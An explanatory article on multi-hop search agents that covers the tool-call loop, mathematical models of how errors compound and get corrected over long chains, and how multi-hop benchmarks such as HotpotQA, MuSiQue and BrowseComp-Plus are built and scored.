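# Multi-hop tool use in language-model agents: repeated querying, hypothesis revision and contradictory evidence

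## How a chain of reasoning and tool calls works

In multi-hop tool use, a language model answers a question whose answer is spread over several documents. The model looks something up, reads the result, and uses it to choose what to look up next, until it has enough to answer. Chatbot research assistants work this way, as do programs that write and repair software. Because each lookup builds on earlier ones, the model can find facts that the question never mentions, but an early mistake can also lead to errors in many later steps.

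Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, generated collections of 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and places. One of their questions is "Which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials?" Because the Norwick Trials are fictional, a model cannot answer closed-book, meaning from its training alone, and has to search.

### The parts of an agent

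A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words that software turns into numbers. It writes one token at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. It cannot open a web page by itself, but it can write a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a search tool followed by a query. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, recognises the request, runs the search and returns the result as text. This returned text is called the observation.

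*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing product. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model produces either a final message or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user with no further tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of calls before then.

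An agent is a language model that chooses tool calls in such a loop, reads the results and decides when to answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, does not count a system without a loop as an agent. Terms for the surrounding software are less consistent. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffold" for added tools and memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the connecting code, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Anthropic also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The same model may score differently with a worse search tool or a lower limit on calls.

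The harness provides two tools for the Norwick question. One takes a query and returns up to three documents, each with an identifier, a title and a snippet. The other opens a single document in full. Calls to either tool count toward a shared limit of twelve, and an agent that reaches the limit must answer with the information it has.

### Four hops to Cobalt Laboratories

The answer is Cobalt Laboratories, and finding it takes four documents. In the example run below, the documents are Xiao and Yu's, but the queries are made up.

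| Hop | Query | Document opened | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norwick Trials curator | Event record | The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation |
| 2 | Halcyon Observatory delegation | Delegation record | Dagny Hollman led the delegation and served as curator |
| 3 | Dagny Hollman biography | Biography | Hollman left Halcyon in 1951 and set up a new organization in Harrowgate |
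| 4 | organization established 1951 Harrowgate | Founding record | Cobalt Laboratories dates from 1951, in Harrowgate, with Hollman as founding director |

The agent needs both of the last two documents. The biography does not name the organization, and the founding record lists Hollman as founding director but does not mention the Norwick Trials. The agent has to match the person, the year and the town across the two before it can answer.

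Each row of the table is a hop, meaning a step from a known fact to a new fact that the next step needs. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a collection of multi-hop questions, represents each question as a graph. Every node is a reasoning step, and an arrow connects one step to another if the later step relies critically on the earlier one's output. The Norwick graph is a straight line, but other graphs branch. For example, one MuSiQue question asks when the establishment that McDonaldization is named after first opened in the country where Horndean is located. An agent can find "McDonald's" and "England" in either order, but it needs both before it can look for the date, 1974.

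The number of hops describes how someone built the question, not how many tool calls an agent makes to answer it. The run in the table makes four hops in eight calls, with one search and one call to open a result for each hop. An agent that finds the delegation record first can skip a hop and make fewer calls, because that record identifies the curator without the event record. Another agent may need five searches for a single hop.

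### The loop in symbols

Researchers write the loop in a compact notation. Call the question $q$. At step $t$ the agent writes a piece of reasoning, or thought, $\tau_t$, and then takes an action $a_t$, which is a tool call or the final answer. A tool call brings back an observation $o_t$. The history after step $t$ is everything so far:

$$H_t = (q, \tau_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, \tau_t, a_t, o_t)$$

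In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a system for training search agents, the thought comes first and the action depends on it:

$$\tau_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for the policy, the model's probabilities over what to write next. The sign $\sim$ means "is a sample from" and the bar $\mid$ means "given". In the first formula, the model samples its thought at step $t$ from the thoughts it might write, given the history up to the previous step. Some agents issue several calls in one round, as *Seer* (2026) allows, and all the results are added to the history before the agent chooses its next step.

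The observation comes from outside the model. *BACAM* (2026), a method for combining trained agents, gives the outside world its own distribution, which in the present notation is

$$o_t \sim \mathcal{E}(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, a_t)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ covers the search engine and the documents behind it. Multiplying the probabilities of every thought, action and observation gives the probability of a whole trajectory, the full record of one run. Two things follow. The same agent can produce different trajectories for the same question, because its steps are samples. And a poor action does more than waste a call: it changes the next observation, which every later step then takes as given. If the first Norwick query asks about the organizing committee instead of the curator, the names of committee members enter the history, and the second query is likely to be about one of them.

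The text a model reads at a given step is its context, which has a maximum length that a long run can exceed. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, therefore write the policy as $\pi(\cdot \mid f(H_{t-1}))$, where $f$ is the procedure that turns the history into context. The simplest $f$ copies everything. In the one described by the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the model sees the question, a running report that serves as compressed memory, and the latest action with its result. In *REDSearcher* (2026), once the context passes a set threshold, the harness deletes all earlier thoughts, calls and observations, keeps the question and a minimal description of the task, and lets the agent start again. This frees space for more searching but discards what the agent had found. A Norwick agent whose harness did this right after the biography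 would lose Hollman's name, the year and the town, and would have to find them again.

Information can be lost even earlier, inside the tool. The browsing tool in *LiteResearcher* returns a page summary written to fit the agent's query, so a detail that the query did not cover may never enter the history.

### Thoughts as actions

The thoughts in this notation are a peculiar ingredient, since they do nothing outside the model. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, the paper behind the loop that many later agents use, handled them by widening the idea of an action. Their question-answering agent had three ordinary actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer. Call the set of ordinary actions $\mathcal{A}$. ReAct enlarges it to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so that at any step the agent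 may also simply write something. Such a thought, $\hat{a}_t$, brings back no observation. Its one effect is on the context $c$:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

The new context is the old one with the thought added at the end. The next action depends on the context, so the thought can influence it. After reading the delegation record, a Norwick agent might write: "The curator is Dagny Hollman. Next, find what Hollman founded." This adds no new documents, but it states the intermediate result in plain words just before the model writes its next query.

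Yao and colleagues list several uses for thoughts, including breaking a question into parts, picking the relevant fact out of a page, proposing a different search after one fails, and putting together the answer. *DeepAgent* (2025) still counts a thought as one type of action, usually with an empty observation. Newer papers more often give thoughts their own symbol, as in the formulas above, but the difference is only in notation.

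### Why one search is often too few

A design that needs less computation would search once, using the question itself as the query, and have the model answer from whatever comes back. In their survey of the field, *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) call this retrieve-then-read and contrast it with designs that alternate searching and reasoning.

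On the Norwick question, retrieve-then-read has a fair chance of finding two of the four documents, the event record and the delegation record, because both mention the Norwick Trials and a curator. The passages that Xiao and Yu print from the other two documents mention neither. The biography shares little with the question beyond the word "organization". The founding record is about Cobalt Laboratories, a name the searcher does not yet know, and the search may instead return founding records for unrelated organizations such as Solstice Foundry and Foxglove Works. Once the agent has the name "Dagny Hollman", the search becomes easy.

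A question may not name everything an agent must search for to answer it. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi et al., 2022) gives the example of a question asking which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made in. The ride's Wikipedia page does not say where it was made, so an agent must first work out that the manufacturer was Mack Rides and then search for that company. Trivedi and colleagues add that the text needed for the second step may not resemble the question in either words or meaning, so a search engine that matches by meaning does not solve the problem. *HyperProve* (2026) gives a longer example from MuSiQue, which asks when the battle of the birthplace of the performer of *III* started. The performer is Stanton Moore, who was born in New Orleans, and the battle started on 14 December 1814. The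 question names neither Moore nor New Orleans.

Some questions don't need a chain of searches. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (2023) sorts questions by how much of the evidence their own wording can retrieve, and a question that names everything it is about may need only one search. If someone asks which of two named rivers is longer, a single query can bring up both. If the collection is very small, like the Norwick documents, a program could skip the searching and give the model everything at once, but the web is too large for that.

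### Choosing a query, revising a hypothesis, settling a contradiction

The Norwick collection also contains a false trail. A second chain of documents leads from the organizing committee through a person named Ilsa Kalvane to an organization called Meridian Analytics, and never connects to the answer. Xiao and Yu scripted a run that follows this trail, using the search tool's real results. The first query, "the Norwick Trials organizing committee", returns the titles of three records, for the committee, the Halcyon Observatory delegation and the Trials themselves. The second query is "Ilsa Kalvane biography".

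At that point the agent must choose its next query. It has several leads and a limited number of calls, so it must judge which lead is worth a call. The delegation record, which identifies the real curator, was second on the first page of results, but the script skips it. No misleading document has affected the search yet. The agent must also decide when to stop. Ji and colleagues point out that an agent that stops too early misses evidence it needs, while one that stops too late makes more calls and takes in more distracting text.

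Now suppose the agent follows Kalvane to the end of the trail and writes that Kalvane was the curator and Meridian Analytics is therefore the answer. It holds two hypotheses, a hypothesis being a candidate answer, or a candidate for an intermediate fact, that the agent is still checking. Then it opens the delegation record and finds Hollman listed as curator. Its task is to revise. Kalvane has to go as curator, and Meridian Analytics has to go too, because the only reason for it was Kalvane. An agent that corrects the first point and keeps the second has done half the job. The documents themselves are in no conflict: Kalvane can have ties to Meridian Analytics while Hollman founded Cobalt Laboratories. The error was in the agent's own guess. (Words like "guess" and "revise" describe what the agent writes and does next. Reid and colleagues make the same reservation about "planning", which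 for them means output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.)

The Norwick documents that Xiao and Yu print contain no contradiction, but one would arise if we added an invented yearbook with the entry "Ilsa Kalvane served as curator of the Norwick Trials." If the Trials had a single curator, either the yearbook or the delegation record is wrong. Even if the agent has read both correctly and held no earlier opinion, it cannot answer until it has a reason to trust one over the other. It could check which record is older, or whether one copied from the other. It could also use the event record, according to which the curator came from the Halcyon delegation, and search for a list of the delegation's members. If Kalvane is missing from a complete list, the agent can reject the yearbook entry. If no such list exists, the honest answer may be to name both candidates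 and explain the conflict. Xiao and Yu built conflicts of this kind into another of their collections, where one record names Maren Morrow as director of the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003 and another names Ines Ashdown.

A failure at any of the three tasks can produce the same wrong answer, Meridian Analytics. One agent never opens the delegation record, another opens it but keeps its old conclusion, and a third accepts the yearbook's claim. A better search engine might help the first agent but would not help the other two. A researcher needs the trajectory to tell these failures apart, so Xiao and Yu log the queries, the documents each search returns, the documents the agent opens and the final answer.

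## What mathematical models say about long chains

The Norwick run takes eight tool calls, but some agents make hundreds for a single request. Several papers use fairly simple mathematics to estimate how the chance of a correct answer changes as chains get longer. Their results differ widely, mainly because the papers make different assumptions about what happens after a mistake.

### If one mistake ruins the run

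Suppose an agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, errors at different steps are independent, and the agent never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting all $t$ steps right is then $p^t$. At 95% accuracy per step, the agent gets through ten steps without error about 60% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a chain can get before success falls to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

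$$H_s(p) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole step. For $s = 0.5$, an accuracy of $p = 0.99$ gives 69 steps and $p = 0.999$ gives 693. Less than one percentage point of accuracy makes the chain ten times as long. The reason is that $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$ when $p$ is near 1, so the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and a tenth of the errors means ten times the steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. To go from 64 steps to 128, for instance, an agent only has to improve from 98.9% to 99.5% per step.

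The formula's result depends on what counts as a step, which isn't obvious. The Norwick run has four hops and eight calls, so at 95% accuracy per step the predicted success rate is 81% if each hop is a step and 66% if each call is. A search that returns nothing useful wastes a call but doesn't make the answer wrong, so the formula should count only the steps that can ruin the answer, and nobody knows that number in advance.

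The assumptions are also false for real agents, and Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as tasks got longer. Errors already in the context lowered it further, except in models trained to reason at length before answering.

Even without such effects, the formula fails when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never errs on half the questions and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, so the formula predicts 50% success at 69 steps, but the true rate is 62%. At 500 steps, the formula predicts less than 1%, but the true rate is still just over 50%.

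Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a version that allows for this. Let $\lambda_t$ be the chance that a run fails at step $t$ if it has not failed before. The chance of surviving $N$ steps is then

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1-\lambda_t)$$

In the invented example, $\lambda_t$ starts at 1% and falls towards zero as the hard questions drop out. This equation holds for any chain because it assumes almost nothing, but making predictions with it requires measuring $\lambda_t$ first.

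One way to lengthen the chain is to check every step before moving on. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes such a checker with four numbers: the chance $c$ that it flags a real error, the chance $r$ that the agent then repairs it, the chance $f$ that it flags a correct step by mistake, and the chance $b$ that the needless "repair" breaks that step. Accuracy per step becomes

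$$p' = p(1-fb) + (1-p)\,cr$$

The check helps only if it removes more errors than it creates, which requires $(1-p)cr > pfb$. Suppose the checker catches 60% of errors, the agent repairs 70% of those, the checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and a fifth of those false flags lead the agent to break a correct step. An agent with 95% per-step accuracy improves to about 96%, and its success over ten steps rises from 60% to 68%. With the same checker, an agent with 99% accuracy falls to 98.4%, and the chain length it can complete half the time drops from 69 steps to 44. The more accurate agent makes fewer errors for the checker to catch and takes more correct steps that a false flag can spoil. A checking step that helped one agent may therefore need testing again when a more accurate agent replaces it.

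### If the agent can correct itself later

An agent may also notice an error several steps after making it. The Norwick agent that took Kalvane for the curator can still open the delegation record and find Hollman. The simplest way to include this is to say that at any step a run is either on track or in error. Let $e$ be the chance that an on-track run goes wrong at the next step, and $r$ the chance that a run in error gets back on track. (This $r$ has nothing to do with the checker's repair rate.) If $x_t$ is the share of runs in error at step $t$, then

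$$x_{t+1} = (1-x_t)\,e + x_t(1-r)$$

The first term counts new errors and the second counts old errors that remain. In the long run the share stops changing. Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t = x^*$ and solving gives

$$x^* = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $r = 0.20$, a fifth of runs are in error at any given late step. The share is already 19% after ten steps.

At the same error rate, only 7.7% of 50-step chains are error-free ($0.95^{50}$), which is the success rate in the first model. With recovery, 80% are on track at step 50, because most of the chains that contain an error have been corrected. The long-run share of chains off track depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $r$, so halving the error rate or doubling the recovery rate lowers it from 20% to 11%.

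Revision can also introduce errors. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) applies the same algebra to teams of agents that revise their answers in rounds. If $\epsilon$ is the share of wrong answers before a round, $c$ the chance that revision spoils a right answer and $r$ the chance that it fixes a wrong one, a round helps only when $\epsilon r > (1-\epsilon)c$. Revision is therefore more likely to hurt teams that start out mostly right. In the experiment the paper analyses, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right by about five to one.

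The weak point of the two-state model is its assumption that $r$ is the same for every error and at every step. With $r = 0.20$, an agent would correct 89% of its errors within ten steps and all of them eventually. In *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), a stronger model judged the runs of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on tool-use tasks. About 19% of the steps were in error, and Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of those errors. The second figure counts recovery at any later point, so it is not an estimate of $r$.

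Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found more recovery in agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. The share corrected ranged from 33% for the web agent to 66% for one of the desktop agents. Together, the two studies fit a mixture, in which agents correct some errors almost at once and others never, better than they fit a constant rate of correction.

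For some errors $r$ is exactly zero. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted 12 language models from 129 points just after an agent had made a real mistake, in tasks such as changing a phone account. For 15 of these mistakes, the program's code made recovery impossible. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases unaided and in 27% with repair guidance. These figures are probably too low for search agents. Full recovery in the study included finishing the task and telling the user, if there was one, about the error. A search agent that has read the wrong page has changed nothing outside its own context and can search again.

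Wang and colleagues add a third state, permanent failure, from which a run never returns. On-track runs go wrong with probability $q = 0.03$ per step, and runs in error fail permanently with probability $b = 0.05$. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have avoided permanent failure without recovery, compared with about 60% with a recovery rate of $r = 0.25$. Extending the calculation shows that the number of surviving runs eventually halves every 23 steps without recovery and every 150 steps with it. To match the slower decline, an agent that never recovered would need to cut its error rate from 3% to under 0.5%. Wang and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration. Their data cannot be used to estimate $r$, because the sample consists of 95 failed runs in which no response ever removed the error and excludes runs that recovered and succeeded.

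Both models also reduce the agent's history to a label such as "on track" or "in error". Since the next action depends on the whole context, two runs with the same label can have very different chances of success. For example, an agent that has written "Kalvane" once has a better chance than one that has written it in ten thoughts and based three searches on it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which models chains of reasoning in a similar way, acknowledges that using such labels is a simplification.

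### Adding up small distortions

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replace right and wrong with degrees. They give the response at each step $t$ a distortion $\Delta_t$ between 0 and 1. Part of it measures how far the facts in the response differ from the expected ones, and part measures how far the response is from them in overall meaning, as a language-processing program computes it. The cumulative distortion over $T$ tool calls is the sum:

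$$D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

No term can exceed 1, so the total can never exceed $T$. The definition alone therefore rules out an exponential explosion of errors, although the paper presents linear growth as the finding that does so. The theorem adds a result about how far a run's total can rise above its expected value.

The argument runs as follows. After each call, form the best forecast of the final total from everything seen so far. The forecast will move as new responses arrive, but its expected change is zero, since any change one could foresee would already be in it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. If no single response can move the forecast by more than $c$, upward and downward moves tend to cancel, and a standard result, Azuma's inequality, limits the excess. With probability at least $1-\eta$, it stays below

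$$c\,\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}$$

The typical total therefore grows in proportion to $T$, while the excess grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many calls allow twice the excess.

Fan and colleagues get a fixed $c$ by assuming that a change in one response can affect later distortions, but that this influence shrinks by a factor $\beta$ with each further call. In a chain without branches, this gives $c = 1 + \alpha/(1-\beta)$, where $\alpha$, at most 1, sets the initial strength of the influence. At $\beta = 0.7$, influence falls below 5% after nine calls, so Fan and colleagues recommend checking against an authoritative source about every nine calls.

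The guarantee is too loose to limit the total for chains of realistic length. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, $c$ is 4.3, and the bound at 95% confidence allows an excess of about 33 over ten calls, even though the largest possible total is 10. The allowed excess first drops below the largest possible total at 113 calls, and the longest chains in the experiments had 60. For their graphs, Fan and colleagues use a much smaller constant, calculated from the assumed decay. This gives a limit of about 9 for ten calls, compared with an average of around 5 for three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

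The experiments do show steady growth of about 0.5 per call, but under controlled conditions. The tools returned stored answers, and the program that wrote the questions used $\beta$ as the probability that a question would depend on earlier ones, so the decay was partly built in. The paper also reports that giving more weight to overall meaning reduces distortion by 80%, but that weight is part of the distortion measure, so changing it does not improve the agent's responses.

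A run can also have a low total distortion and still give a wrong answer. Suppose that in one Norwick run, every response names the right person or place but leaves out half the expected detail. Four responses with a distortion of 0.5 each make a total of 2, and the agent still reaches Cobalt Laboratories. In a second run, one response wrongly names Kalvane as curator, for a distortion of 1, and every later response about Kalvane is perfect. The total is only 1, but the agent reaches the wrong answer, Meridian Analytics. Adding distortions treats the steps as separate contributions, but a multi-hop answer depends on every link being correct. The decay assumption also fails here, because the curator's identity matters as much at the fourth hop as at the second. A check every nine calls would come too late for this run, which ends after eight.

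### If the agent stops before it can refute a false claim

So far the chain has had a fixed length, but agents decide when to answer. *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark in which agents often adopt a planted false answer, includes a theorem about this decision. In the theorem, an agent has read a false claim, the documents that refute it are available, and refuting it takes $m$ stages of progress.

For example, using the Halcyon membership list to refute the invented yearbook entry for Kalvane takes four stages ($m = 4$): linking the curator to the delegation, finding a list without Kalvane on it, confirming that the list is complete, and confirming that the Trials had only one curator. The third stage is necessary because a short search snippet may leave out names that are on the full list.

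In this theorem $s$ is the probability that the agent stops and answers at a given point, and $p$ is the chance that a further search makes progress. (Both letters had other meanings in the formula for chain length.) Before each search, then, one of three things happens next: the agent stops, with probability $s$; it searches and advances a stage, with probability $(1-s)p$; or it searches and learns nothing useful, and the situation repeats. Since the third outcome only postpones the other two, the chance of advancing before stopping is $(1-s)p$ divided by the sum of the first two probabilities. The agent must do this $m$ times, so with unlimited searches its chance of completing the refutation is

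$$\left(\frac{(1-s)p}{s+(1-s)p}\right)^m$$

For $m = 4$, $s = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, this is 45%. A limit of twelve further searches already gives 43%. Raising the limit beyond that adds little, because an agent that has stopped does not use its remaining calls.

If every search makes progress, $p$ is 1 and the expression reduces to $(1-s)^m$, so the chance of a false answer is $1-(1-s)^m$. For the same four stages, this is 34% if the chance of stopping at each stage is 10%, and 94% if it is 50%. *DRNoise* proves that an agent with this failure rate could still score 100% when the false document is absent, because it might stop early only after seeing a direct answer. Perfect accuracy on clean documents therefore does not guarantee any level of accuracy on contaminated ones.

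These percentages describe a worst case. The theorem gives the lowest possible success rate for an agent that never repeats a claim it has refuted, given only an upper limit on its chance of stopping and a lower limit on its chance of progress. Real agents may do better, or may do worse if they never search for the right records and $p$ is zero.

The proviso can also fail. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent had to name a supplier whose April shipments all arrived on time. It found a record of a shipment due at 11:30 and received at 12:06, found the same record again two searches later, and still named that supplier. The theorem includes a separate probability of giving the false answer after refuting it, but does not explain why this happens. Lowering $s$ would not have helped this agent, because it already had the evidence it needed before it stopped.

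### What the models predict and what they leave open

Three of these models include something the agent cannot undo: an uncorrected error, a permanently failed state, or a premature answer. In these models, the chance of success keeps falling as the task gets longer. It levels off only in the two-state model, where the agent can still correct any error later. If two agents are equally accurate per step but one finds its errors sooner or keeps searching longer, the gap in their success rates should therefore widen as questions get longer.

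However, a graph of success against length cannot show which model is right. Success also levels off, at 50%, in the invented mixture of easy and hard questions, without any corrections. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to follow individual errors through the trajectories. Even then, hard questions may produce both more first errors and more later ones, so a run of errors does not prove that the first caused the rest. Inserting errors at random points and comparing the results with unaltered runs avoids this problem. The *DRNoise* theorem needs different measurements, since the paper does not estimate $s$ or $p$ for any agent.

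The way researchers grade steps can also make it impossible to detect when an agent recovers from an error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared each call with a fixed sequence of correct values. After a first error, agents returned to that sequence in 0 of 580 cases, because they could no longer work out the values it required. An agent that corrected itself 20% of the time would have got the same score as one that never did.

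## How multi-hop benchmarks are built and what their scores show

A benchmark is a set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. Much of the evidence about search agents comes from benchmarks, so it matters whether their questions need several steps. Such questions are harder to write than they look, because a question can mention three facts even though a reader needs only one of them to find the answer.

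### HotpotQA and its shortcuts

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) collected about 113,000 questions by following links between Wikipedia articles. If the opening paragraph of one article links to another, the second article's subject can act as a bridge. To find out when Radiohead's singer was born, for example, a reader first has to learn that the singer is Thom Yorke. Paid workers read the opening paragraphs of both articles and wrote a question meant to require both. Other questions ask for a comparison, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. In one version of the test, the model receives the two paragraphs behind the question and eight distractors that share words with it. In the harder version, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

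Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, showed that a model could often skip a hop. One question is about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The model is meant to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, and then that the bonobo was formerly called the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs provided is about an animal, so the model can find the answer without looking up the reserve.

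Min and colleagues measured the problem with a model that read each paragraph separately and could not combine information from two. It scored 67 on F1, a 0-to-100 measure of how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer. The best published system at the time scored about 70. People scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues also examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both hops. Jiang and Bansal (2019) found in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that models could often locate the answer by matching words between the question and a sentence, and that scores dropped sharply on versions of the benchmark that blocked this.

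### Composing questions from single hops

MuSiQue builds its questions by joining existing single-hop questions. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Trivedi and colleagues use a short calculation to show why shortcuts are a danger. A model that works through all $k$ hops succeeds with probability $p^k$, as in the previous section, but a model that guesses the last answer without the earlier hops succeeds with probability $r$, however long the chain. With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$, working through every hop is more likely to succeed than guessing on two-hop questions (64% versus 50%) but less likely on four-hop questions (41% versus 50%). Adding hops therefore increases the advantage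 of guessing, unless the question writers keep $r$ very low.

The benchmark's builders removed second questions that a model could answer without the linking name. To find them, they deleted the name, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and gave the question to a trained model along with the right paragraph and nine distractors. They discarded the question if the model still did well, which left only 26.5% of the second questions. On the finished benchmark, a model limited to one paragraph scored 32 F1, compared with 65 on HotpotQA.

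MuSiQue also has a version in which each question appears twice, once with a necessary fact missing from the supplied paragraphs. A model earns points only if it correctly identifies which of the two is answerable. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 36 to 2 on this version.

The best system, which answered one hop at a time, scored 58 on two-hop questions and 28 on four-hop questions. A model that read everything in one pass scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, possibly because it wasn't following them. Similar scores across question lengths therefore don't prove that a model handles long chains well.

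### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

HotpotQA and MuSiQue were built when models mostly read preselected paragraphs. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions for agents that search the live web. The question writers started from an obscure fact and worked backwards to a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. Thousands of characters fit at least one of these clues, so an agent may need many searches to find the right one, but a few are enough to check a candidate.

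A question's writer knows that the intended answer fits the clues, but it is much harder to be sure that no other answer does. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, removed 13 questions as ambiguous, including one that asks for the username of a story's author when the story credits three. They also found a question about an author who later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name.

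### What a fixed collection of documents makes possible

BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so when an agent answers wrongly, evaluators cannot tell from the answer whether it failed to find the evidence or misread it. The web and its search engines also change, so two agents tested a month apart are tested under slightly different conditions. *CAFE* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, cites these changes as a reason to test on a fixed collection of documents.

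Chen and colleagues built a benchmark with a collection of 100,195 documents. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with web search, each question and its answer, and asked for pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. This left 830 questions, with about six evidence documents each. To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues also split each question into simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them.

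The students also marked gold documents, which contain the final answer explicitly or by implication. For example, an author's list of publications is gold if the question asks how many publications the author has. By this definition, the founding record of Cobalt Laboratories would be gold for the Norwick question, although it never mentions the Norwick Trials. An agent can therefore open a gold document and still lack the evidence that its answer is correct.

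Chen and colleagues tested the same agents with each of two search tools, keeping everything else fixed. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that compares meanings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
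| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

A better search tool improved every model's score and changed their ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with the first tool but lower with the second.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly, without a search, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Most of its errors with a search tool therefore came from failing to retrieve the evidence rather than failing to use it. Running this experiment on the live web would require identifying the evidence first.

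A fixed collection has its own biases. The 830 questions are probably easier than the full set, because Chen and colleagues dropped those for which o3 and the students could not assemble the evidence even when given the answer. The collection is also much smaller than the web. Adding millions of ordinary web pages, for a total of 9.8 million, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better search tool. Chen and colleagues conclude that size makes little difference to comparisons, but they tested only two weak agents this way. *CORE* (2026), a search method, uses a later version with 553 million documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) keeps the original documents but has agents search the files with command-line tools instead of a search index.

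### Scoring each step

*FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) again uses chains of known length. It has 200 questions of one to six hops about shares, funds and economic statistics, with a reference answer for every hop. A typical question asks which of several companies had the highest cash flow in one quarter, and when that company published an earlier annual report. A correct final answer scores 1. Otherwise, the agent's score is half the fraction of the step answers that appear in its response, so a response with three out of six scores 0.25.

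These scores provide a rough test of the formula $p^t$ from the previous section. If each hop were as hard as a one-hop question and one error made the final answer wrong, the six-hop score would be the one-hop score to the sixth power. The last column shows this predicted score.

| | One hop | Six hops | Predicted for six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94 | 64 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 31 | 29 |
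| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86 | 9 | 41 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67 | 38 | 9 |

The formula's estimates are close for the experts and for Claude, but far too high for DeepSeek and far too low for Kimi, which had the best six-hop score of any model. Partial credit could explain Kimi's result, since a wrong answer can still earn up to half a point. It makes DeepSeek's result even harder to explain, because only 1 of DeepSeek's 9 points came from correct final answers. Accuracy on single hops evidently doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles a chain of them. The numbers are rough, however, because there are only 21 six-hop questions, so each is worth almost five points, and the longer questions also mention more companies and dates. The models date from late 2025.

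### Questions that need calculation and judgement

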